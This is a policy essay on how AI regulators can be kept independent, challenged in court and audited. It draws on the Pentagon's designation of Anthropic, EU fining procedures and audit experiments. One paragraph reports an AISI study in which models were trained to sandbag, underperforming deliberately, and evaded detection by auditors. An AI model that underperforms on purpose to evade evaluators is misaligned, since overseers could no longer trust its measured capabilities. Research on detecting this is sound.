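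Publication is the weakest part of Freedman's plan. He wants many institutions to share the findings, so that no administration can suppress an inconvenient result. But he wrote in the week of the Slaughter ruling, and by August Congress was asking why CAISSI, the centre of his design, had stopped publishing. Some secrecy is reasonable, but deciding which details are too dangerous to release is a judgment about risk, and under his plan people who answer to the Commerce Secretary would make it. He would also take accreditation away from private testers that lost their independence. That power over private organisations is probably executive power, so the President could dismiss whoever exercised it.

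Publishing measurements may matter more than having separate offices for measurement and decisions. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and also sets the safety standards. Critics can use that data to argue that a standard is too weak. An AI agency could also do both jobs if it published its methods and results, explained separately what level of risk it had chosen and why, and let an outside reviewer see whatever it had to keep secret.

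### Terms, money and jobs

Long fixed terms protect officials from a change of government, but a renewable term makes them depend on whoever renews it. James Madison relied on this dependence in 1789, when he proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a number of years unless the President removed him sooner. The Comptroller would then depend on the President to keep the job and on the Senate to get it again. A single term of about seven years avoids dependence on reappointment. Countries other than the United States can also limit dismissal to proven misconduct.

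Regulators can raise money from developers without having to please them if a law makes every developer pay a fee set by a formula, using a measure such as revenue or computing power. But there are few leading AI developers. If five companies paid equal shares and one left the country, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. Funding the regulator from taxes spreads the cost more widely but exposes it to annual budget decisions. A sensible approach would combine a compulsory fee with a budget that the legislature fixes for several years at a time, so that neither one company nor one hostile committee could cut it quickly.

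A cooling-off period stops officials from going straight to a company they have overseen, but in AI it can be expensive for the official. Mukunda compares the $1.5 million a researcher could earn with the $150,000 a government job pays. A one-year ban on working for any developer after she left government could cost her ten times her annual government salary. Kratsios wants to recruit such people for short "tours of duty", and a long general ban would put most of them off. A narrower rule could bar her only from companies whose models she had tested, and pay her while she waited. This would protect her judgment from the influence of future employers, but a minister who could dismiss her could still put pressure on her.

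Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example of an overseer funded by the company it oversees. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and gave up the right to take it back, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing the money. But the trust will eventually run out, and Meta has already added to it once, so the board still has a reason to care what the company thinks of it.

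Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that similar bodies at AI companies have irrevocable funding and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. They report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on whether posts stay up, and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% at least in part. The 75% figure is the board's own count, and adopting part of a recommendation can mean very little. The board can order Meta to restore a post but cannot make it change the rule that led to the removal. An AI company could similarly give a board secure funding but no say over whether to release a model.

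### Independent of everyone

In 1937 a committee that President Franklin Roosevelt had set up called America's independent agencies a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government, and Roberts's Supreme Court majority takes much the same view. If nobody can dismiss a regulator, cut its budget or tell it what to do, it is hard to see how the public could correct it.

The objection that independence weakens democratic control is strongest when a regulator decides how much risk other people must bear. Elected politicians should be able to change that decision by openly passing a law that applies to future cases. The objection is much weaker when independence protects test results from political interference. Voters gain nothing if a minister can order a tester to report that a dangerous model is safe, and they cannot hold the minister responsible for an order they never hear about.

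Officials can answer for their decisions without taking orders on what to decide. A legislature can question a commissioner every month, courts can overturn her decisions, and outside experts can check her tests, even if no minister can tell her what to find. Sotomayor noted that the FTC's priorities had shifted from one president to the next even while its commissioners were protected from dismissal.

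The protection also means that a commissioner who is slow or unimaginative, but breaks no rule, could keep her job for seven years, which is a long time in AI. A shorter term would end her tenure sooner, but it would also give the next government an earlier chance to replace a good commissioner with a loyal one.

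## How an AI regulator's decisions can be challenged

If ministers cannot sack a commissioner for a bad decision, the people it harms need another way to get it corrected. A challenge channel is a procedure by which someone affected can have a regulator's decision, or its failure to decide, re-examined. Anyone who designs one has to settle six things:

1. who may use it: the developer alone, or also its customers, its rivals and the public;
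2. what they may challenge: final orders only, or also demands for documents, published test results and inaction;
3. who hears the challenge;
4. how long people have to bring it;
5. the standard of review, meaning how closely the reviewer examines the decision;
6. what the reviewer can do about a bad decision.

A right to challenge a decision can be generous in one respect but worth little because it is narrow in another. Under one of the procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March 2026, a company that receives notice of its exclusion has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). This gives the company quick access to a senior court, but only the company that received the notice can petition, so a shipyard that loses a supplier because of the exclusion cannot.

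### Four kinds of challenge

Suppose an agency bans a model because it scored 62 on a test of dangerous abilities and the limit is 60. The developer thinks the true score is 57.

| Channel | Who looks again | What they ask | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | Other staff at the agency | Is the score right? | Rerun the test and change the decision |
| Complaint to an ombudsman | An independent official | Did the agency treat the developer properly? | Investigate and recommend, but not order |
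| Appeal on the merits | A tribunal or court | Is the score really above 60? | Replace the agency's decision with its own |
| Judicial review | A court | Did the agency have the power to ban the model, act fairly and have a rational basis for the figure of 62? | Cancel the decision and usually send it back |

Internal reconsideration is the cheapest and fastest way to challenge a decision, but officials may not want to embarrass their colleagues by reversing them. An ombudsman is free for the complainant and is most useful when an agency has ignored letters or lost a file. In judicial review, a judge who suspects that the agency's test score is wrong should still uphold a ban based on it if the agency ran a sound test and explained its result.

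An appeal on the merits is probably the best protection when a developer disputes a measurement or the size of a fine. It is less suitable when the developer thinks the limit itself should be higher. A tribunal that raised the limit would be deciding how much risk the public must bear, and its members usually have no better claim to make that choice than the agency. Legislators can set different standards of review for these two kinds of dispute. In 2024 the British Parliament allowed full appeals against fines under its new rules for large technology companies, but only the narrower judicial review standard for most other decisions.

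### A €600 million fine in the EU

Suppose an EU AI Office investigation finds that a model provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion withheld test results. Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, which here would be €600 million, and the 2026 amendments did not change that cap. AI companies have hardly tested the Commission's new powers, but most stages of the procedure have long been used in competition cases.

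The Commission first has to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives the provider access to the Commission's file on it, apart from confidential material such as a rival's business secrets. The file may contain evidence that helps the provider, such as an email in which an official said that a summary of the tests would be enough. The Commission then gives a reasoned decision and sets a fine in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

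If the Commission imposes the full €600 million, the provider has two months and ten days to sue in the EU's General Court. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or used its powers for an improper purpose. The judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the decision, but they give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments.

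Suing does not suspend the fine. The provider can ask the court for interim relief, but it must show that it has an arguable case, that it risks serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. A fine rarely does irreparable harm to a company of this size, since the Commission can repay the money, so the provider will normally have to pay provisionally or supply a bank guarantee. It would have a better argument against an order to withdraw its model, because customers who leave may not return. Even then, EU judges are often reluctant to count lost sales as irreparable.

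The court can decide the size of the fine for itself, and may cancel, reduce or increase it. In 2022 the General Court rejected part of the Commission's case against Google over Android phones and cut the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. If the judges found that the AI provider had withheld one test rather than three, they could cut the €600 million fine to, say, €250 million without sending the case back. Either side could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

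Now suppose that the AI Office hears about the missing tests and does nothing.

| Right | The provider, if fined | A company that builds on the model | A rival developer | A citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint to the AI Office about the model | Not needed | Yes | No | No |
| Hearing and access to the file | Yes | No general right | No general right | No |
| Lawsuit in the EU courts | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Almost never |
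| Complaint to the European Ombudsman | Yes | Yes, if based in the EU | Yes, if based in the EU | Yes |

Anyone can ask the Commission in writing to act. If it has taken no position after two months, the EU treaties give a person two more months to sue over its failure to act. But a letter of refusal counts as a position and rules out that lawsuit. To challenge either the refusal or the silence in court, a complainant generally has to show that the decision she wanted concerns her directly and individually.

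The Court of Justice has read "individually" narrowly since 1963, when it rejected a challenge by Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, because anybody could enter the clementine trade. Anybody can use a chatbot too, so the more people a dangerous model threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. A rival company has a somewhat better chance, because in subsidy disputes the court has heard competitors who took part in the Commission's procedure and whose market position suffered significantly. It is unclear whether the court will extend this to AI. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission for unreasonable delay but cannot make it open a case.

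Officials can expect years in court if they fine a provider, but at most a critical letter if they close the file. This encourages leniency even when no company has tried to capture the regulator. EU competition law partly remedies this by entitling complainants with a legitimate interest to reasons if their complaint is rejected, and they can challenge the rejection in court. Legislators could give the same right to companies that build on an AI model and to established consumer groups. The AI Office would then have to spend time answering weak complaints, and some rivals would use the procedure to harass each other.

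### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most contested challenge so far to a government decision about an AI developer arose from military purchasing. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. He was acting as a customer, not a safety regulator, but the case is relevant because it tested whether courts will protect a developer from punishment, require officials to give genuine reasons, and get a powerful department to comply.

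In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out a largely undisputed history. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

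Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that hidden flaws in an AI model are hard to find, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also noted that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Part of this worry is reasonable, because a commander cannot rely on software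 that may refuse an order. Nobody disputed that the department could buy its AI from someone else.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military gets AI during a war.

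The final rulings also went opposite ways.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk? | Under her statute, covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Under its statute, manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it responded to failed contract talks |
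| Did Anthropic need a chance to reply first? | Yes, because the government had shown no urgency | No, because of urgent national security needs |
| Result | She set the designation aside and granted an injunction | The designation stands |

The first disagreement is mostly about wording. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm commentary, adds that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that the other statute requires a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that both statutes concern malicious conduct, which does not include a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

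The wording of a statute cannot explain the disagreement about speech. Under the test Lin applied, once Anthropic showed that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that criticism. She found that it had not proved this. Talks had stayed cordial in private, nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

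The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the criticism and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm plainly dislikes the ruling, but the finding is indeed hard to reconcile with a memorandum that complains about the press. A stronger argument for the government is that the restrictions on Claude would have led to the same result on their own. But that does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic.

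Lin also examined when and how the government produced its reasons. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. The risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the official explanation was a pretext. Seventeen former national security officials agreed with her in an October brief, writing that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

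Lin recorded that the government had obeyed her injunction for more than five months, but Hegseth never withdrew his order to contractors, even though the government's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory basis for it. In the 27 days before the injunction, law firms advised contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. An order can therefore do much damage before a court reviews it, even when the government cannot defend it.

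Anthropic's victory in California also brought less relief than it first appeared to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government "only had to win once", because the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation that still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Hegseth responded to that ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". An AI regulator with several overlapping powers could likewise exhaust a developer by making it challenge each measure separately. Legislators could reduce this risk by sending all challenges to measures based on the same facts to one court, though this would remove the chance of a second court's opinion.

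On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects the full court to grant this one because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold at both sides' request.

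### Judicial review in the United States and Britain

American courts normally review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions. A judge checks whether the agency considered what Congress told it to consider, dealt with the important aspects of the problem, and gave an explanation that fits the evidence, not whether she would have made the same decision. In the leading case, from 1983, the road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court ruled against it because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI agency that banned a model without considering whether to disable only the model's dangerous function could lose for the same reason.

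Courts also used to defer to agencies on the meaning of the law. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's expert view persuasive. Congress can still give agencies discretion. For example, if a statute tells an agency to define "dangerous capability", judges check that the definition stays within the limits Congress set and rests on sound reasons.

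*Loper Bright* makes it risky for an agency to regulate AI by stretching a statute that Congress wrote for something else. It has much less effect on factual findings, such as whether a model passed a test. It also may not have removed deference on national security. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit majority read unclear parts of the procurement law in the government's favour on national security grounds. This seems to bring back some of the deference that *Loper Bright* abolished, in the kind of case where an AI developer is most likely to need an independent judge.

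Congress can also block this sort of review. It exempted export-control decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer that receives an order like the directive of June 2026 has to rely mainly on the Constitution or argue that the official acted wholly outside the statute. An agency's inaction is hard to challenge too. In 1985 the Supreme Court refused to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and it held that courts should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Members of the public also have the problem of showing that a decision injured them in particular.

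British judicial review is broadly similar in substance but allows more people to sue. A claimant needs the court's permission and a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which campaign groups often have. She must act promptly, and within three months at most. The court can quash a decision that was unlawful, procedurally unfair or so unreasonable that no sensible authority could have made it. UK AISI issues no orders, so a court currently has little to quash. A developer could try to challenge the publication of a damaging report, but a claim that the institute should have tested a different danger would probably fail.

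### Secret evidence and emergency halts

A regulator has reason to withhold evidence from the public when publishing it could help attackers, but this seldom justifies withholding it from the developer, who needs it to repair the model. Withholding evidence from the developer is easier to defend when disclosure would expose an informant or an intelligence source.

American courts have set minimum requirements for labelling an organisation a security risk. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Unless the government can show a specific need for urgency, it must notify an organisation before applying such a label, disclose the unclassified evidence, and accept at least a written reply. Lin relied on these requirements in Anthropic's case. She noted that the government had since filed its entire record in public, so secrecy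 could not explain why it had given Anthropic no notice.

Britain uses special advocates when evidence must stay secret. These security-cleared lawyers see the material and argue for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss it with that party afterwards. An AI regulator could pair a special advocate with a security-cleared engineer, and give the developer a summary detailed enough to answer. This would be slow, because few engineers have both the clearance and the knowledge. The developer could still lose because of an error that only its own staff would have recognised.

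Some orders to halt an activity must take effect before the affected party can reply. Lin accepted that the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group would otherwise move it. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice to Anthropic partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But the war does not show that Anthropic had to lose its contracts before it could reply. The department also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. It could argue that removal takes time and that it wanted to avoid becoming more dependent on Claude in the meantime, but it could probably have waited two weeks for a written reply.

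The AI Act borrows a sensible rule from EU product safety law. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authorities restrict its model. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A stricter version would define urgency as serious harm that is likely to occur before a hearing could take place. The urgent restriction would cover only the dangerous function where possible, and would expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Each extension would require stronger evidence.

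If three of every ten halted models turn out to be harmless, their developers lose two weeks of business, and their customers lose a product they may depend on. Compensation would help the developers, but it might also make officials too nervous to stop a dangerous model. A judge might also let a halt on a dangerous model expire while the regulator is still gathering proof.

### Judges who do not know the technology

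At the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description fits large AI models in general, since nobody can fully explain their behaviour. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity is a poor reason for excluding one company.

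Lin relied on sworn evidence from Anthropic's executives, which the government did not rebut. They explained that a model on the department's systems does not change by itself, that Anthropic cannot reach it or shut it down, and that the department tests each new version before using it. Michael had warned in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. Lin could use this retreat as evidence without knowing much about machine learning. Her task would have been harder if the government had produced a competent expert.

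Challenges to an AI regulator's decisions could go to a specialist tribunal that includes engineers. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal normally has a lawyer in the chair and two other members, who may be economists or accountants. Alternatively, an ordinary court could appoint a neutral adviser, as American judges already can. In both cases, qualified people often have ties to a developer or to the regulator. Judges may also defer to an adviser as uncritically as they would to an agency. To limit that, advisers should put their advice in writing so that both sides can dispute it, though this would probably add several weeks to a case.

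### Whistleblowers and delay

Some of the people who know most about a bad decision have no right to challenge it. For example, a tester at an AI regulator might find a dangerous result, only for a manager to ignore it and approve the model. The developer has its approval and will not complain, the public does not know about the result, and the tester is not personally affected in the way a court requires. EU law protects people who report a developer's breaches of the AI Act, but it is less clear where someone should report that the regulator itself ignored those breaches.

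A workable arrangement would let staff at the regulator or a developer take such a report to an outside reviewer, who would see the secret evidence, answer within three months, and could make the regulator reconsider. The law should forbid dismissing or demoting someone for using the channel in good faith. Some reports will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, and investigating them takes time away from testing. The protection is also imperfect, because a manager can guess who reported a result that only four people saw.

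Rich companies can challenge a decision just to delay it. Suppose a restriction would cost a developer €2 million a day in profit. Delaying it for a year is worth €730 million, which is more than the maximum fine in the EU example. If the product stays on sale during the case, suing can be profitable even when the company has almost no chance of winning. A regulator with a small legal budget may then settle for a weaker rule or not act at all.

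Long litigation can correct a regulator's mistakes as well as obstruct its work. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in the market for computer chips. The case moved between the two EU courts until 2024, when Intel won. A shorter procedure with no second appeal would have saved years but might have left a wrongful fine in place.

The best protection against delay is to keep an order in force during the case unless a court suspends it, as EU law does. Courts can also set a fixed timetable, charge interest on unpaid fines, and require a company to raise all its arguments at the start. These rules are hardest on small developers, because a start-up with one product may go bankrupt under a wrongful ban before it wins its case, while a company with €20 billion in turnover can survive one for a year. Courts could hear small companies' cases first, but larger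 companies, including those with a good case, would then wait longer for a ruling.

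## Who audits the regulator

Courts review only the decisions that somebody challenges, so they may never hear about a dangerous model that an agency wrongly approved. Auditors can find such mistakes because they choose what to examine.

### Three different audits

Suppose a developer says its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. A private firm tests the model and agrees, and the government agency that accredited the firm lets the model go on sale. An outsider could check the developer, the firm or the agency.

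| Subject of the audit | What the auditor asks | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Did the developer run the tests it promised, and does the model really refuse? | A private firm or government testers |
| The private auditor | Was the firm competent, and was it free to fail the model? | The agency that accredits or registers the firm |
| The public regulator | Does the agency accredit competent firms, treat developers alike and act on bad results? | A national audit office or an inspector general |

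People who call for "AI audits" mostly mean audits of companies. For example, the external auditor in the White House Accord of September 2026 would examine the companies that signed it, but would not report on how well the Commerce Department oversees them.

An audit of the regulator should cover how the agency uses its powers. A judge can decide whether one order was lawful, but an auditor can read every demand for documents the agency sent in a year. The auditor might notice that nine out of ten went to a company that had criticised the minister, even if each demand was lawful on its own.

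The auditor also needs to know whether the agency's tests work, and can start by repeating a random sample of them. If 20 repeated tests all agree with the agency's results, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agency's error rate is below about 14%, because an agency with a higher error rate would pass all 20 checks less than 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Sixty matching results would lower that limit to about 5%. No agency tests 60 advanced models a year, but each evaluation contains many separate tasks, and the auditor could sample those instead.

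An auditor who repeats a badly designed test will get the same wrong answer. A tougher check is to give the agency a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether its staff find it. UK AISI researchers tried something similar in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Publishing that result was honest, and an outside auditor would want to know whether the institute had improved since.

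Whether a regulator treats companies consistently is harder to measure. Agarwal and colleagues could compare state and federal bank examiners because both had inspected the same banks many times. There are too few leading AI developers for a similar statistical comparison. An auditor could instead remove the developer's name from a file, give it to two teams in the agency and compare their conclusions, though experienced testers may recognise a model from the way it writes.

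The auditor looks for conflicts of interest by comparing officials' investments, past employers and job applications with the decisions they made. The auditor should also examine decisions not to act, which courts seldom review. This is possible only if officials write down why they closed a file, because ignoring a warning, unlike opening an investigation, may leave no other record.

Auditors should not judge whether a regulator has been given the right target. British law bars the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, from questioning the merits of a government's policy objectives. If a legislature has decided how much risk from AI the public should accept, an auditor can report that the regulator is allowing more.

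### How other public bodies face review

| Reviewer | Who appoints | What it can see | Does it publish? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | The monarch, at the request of the House of Commons, for one ten-year term | Departments' documents, by law | Yes | The government answers the parliamentary committee that takes up the report |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The President, with the Senate's consent, for one 15-year term | Federal agencies' records, with some limits on intelligence | Yes, apart from classified material | The agency must tell Congress within 180 days what it will do |
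| US inspectors general | In large departments, the President, with the Senate's consent | The department's records | Mostly | The department must decide what to do about each recommendation |
| IMF's Independent Evaluation Office | The IMF's executive board, for one six-year term | Internal papers and staff | Yes | Management must draw up a plan for the recommendations that the board endorses |
| International nuclear peer review | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) picks a team when a country invites one | What the host shows it | If the host agrees | No, though a follow-up visit is usual |
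| Office for Regulatory Performance (UK proposal) | A statute would make it independent of ministers | Left for legislation | Yes | It would report to Parliament |

The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine both CAISSI and the export bureau. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice and reasons required by law. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. GAO is safer because it works for Congress and only investigates and reports. The Slaughter ruling left Congress free to protect that role.

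The best-known report by a standing evaluator is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), from the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF warns governments about dangers to their economies, but the report found that it gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. In 2006, IMF economists wrote that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading their credit risk among many investors, and they recommended American and British methods of supervision to other countries.

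The evaluators blamed groupthink, a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major crisis, departments that did not share what they knew, and what they called intellectual capture. Some senior staff told them that expressing strongly contrary views could ruin a career. The IMF's own evaluators found that it had missed the danger even though it had plenty of capacity, with hundreds of well-trained economists and access to finance ministries around the world. The report appeared more than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, too late to help in that crisis. But it shows that an office funded by the IMF can criticise the IMF severely, probably because the office's director serves a single term and cannot join the fund's staff afterwards.

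In 2024 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance in *Who watches the watchdogs?* The office would regularly examine British regulators' performance and help parliamentary committees question them. The committee thought Parliament had too little time and expertise to do this properly for dozens of regulators. The government of the day did not take up the idea. Even if it had, the office might not have covered UK AISI, because AISI issues no rules and is not formally a regulator.

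Cohen and colleagues propose an Office of Government Integrity for the United States to oversee how agencies use technical systems and data, and to disclose any abuse. They explain that members of the public cannot do this work by requesting documents, because the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets even after a company has given them to a regulator. Illinois has added a similar exemption for some information under its new AI law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Such exemptions may be necessary, but they make it much more important to have a reviewer with a legal right to see the files.

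The European Court of Auditors can examine the EU AI Office as part of the Commission, GAO can examine CAISI as part of the Commerce Department, and the NAO can examine UK AISI through its parent department. The European Ombudsman can also investigate complaints about the AI Office. None of these reviewers appears to have published a full review of how an AI regulator or testing body does its work. Two of them published reports on AI in 2024, but neither report dealt with the oversight of AI developers. The European Court of Auditors examined the Commission's support for AI investment and found its targets vague and its monitoring weak, and the NAO examined how British departments use AI.

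The Commission's enforcement powers are too new for a useful audit of results, but auditors could already examine whether the AI Office has the staff and methods it needs. Auditors could also find out why CAISSI stopped publishing its reports. They would need only interviews and emails, not knowledge of machine learning.

### The nuclear regulator that passed its review

In June 2007 the IAEA sent a team of foreign experts to review Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency at the government's invitation. The agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After about a week, the team concluded that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. It considered the agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy promotion office but suggested that the law could make this clearer. Japan had not hosted a follow-up mission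 by March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament then set up a ten-member commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission had legal powers to obtain documents, held its hearings in public and interviewed more than a thousand people. In its 2012 report, it called the disaster "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulators had not made the company fix it.

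The comparison is a little unfair to the 2007 team, because Kurokawa's commission knew which danger to look for. The team had come to compare Japan's system with international standards, not to reassess the tsunami risk. But its remit included the safety agency's independence, and it accepted an arrangement that the commission later considered a main cause of the disaster. It relied heavily on the agency's self-assessment and on what officials told it. As guests, its members also had reason to be polite, and their favourable report may have reassured people who should have been worried.

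Peer review can work when the regulator under review wants to improve. In 2016 an IAEA team told Japan's new nuclear regulator to strengthen its inspections, and parliament changed the law the following year. AI testing institutes in several countries already run joint tests, so they could probably review one another's methods fairly easily. They would find it much harder to report that a minister was interfering with another institute's work, because they depend on the same ministers for cooperation.

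### Auditors who do not depend on the company

The best experimental evidence about auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied what happened when this arrangement changed in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

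The researchers worked with 473 plants over two years and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules. Instead of choosing its own auditor, each plant in this group was randomly assigned one, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

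Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

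The experiment introduced the four main changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved little, since an auditor could still have invented the figures to avoid a trip.

AI developers who hire their own safety auditors create the same conflict of interest as the Gujarati plants did, and central payment would remove it in the same way. Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but perhaps only three or four firms can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and each will soon have worked for every developer. Random assignment also spreads a developer's secrets among more firms. Repeat measurements are harder too, because engineers do not yet have an agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its users, as they do for particles in a chimney.

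Most of the reform also makes sense for auditing a regulator. An agency should not choose or pay its own auditor, and the auditor should draw files at random and have someone else repeat part of the audit. The effect on pollution is much less likely to carry over. Plants cleaned up because the pollution board could close them, but no comparable body can close a regulator that gets a bad report. Any response depends on whether a legislature or a minister cares about the findings.

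*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment by the same four economists, who arranged extra inspections for randomly chosen Gujarati plants. Compliance improved only slightly. The board's own inspectors had been good at guessing which plants were the worst, so the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than theirs did. The economists estimated that inspecting a plant the board had picked reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one. An AI agency that tests one developer more than another may therefore be using good judgment, and an auditor should ask for its reasons before calling it biased.

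### Private regulators under a public licence

Governments could also leave most of the testing to private bodies and supervise those bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want from regulation and license several private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in theory, not on leniency, because the government would measure their results and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

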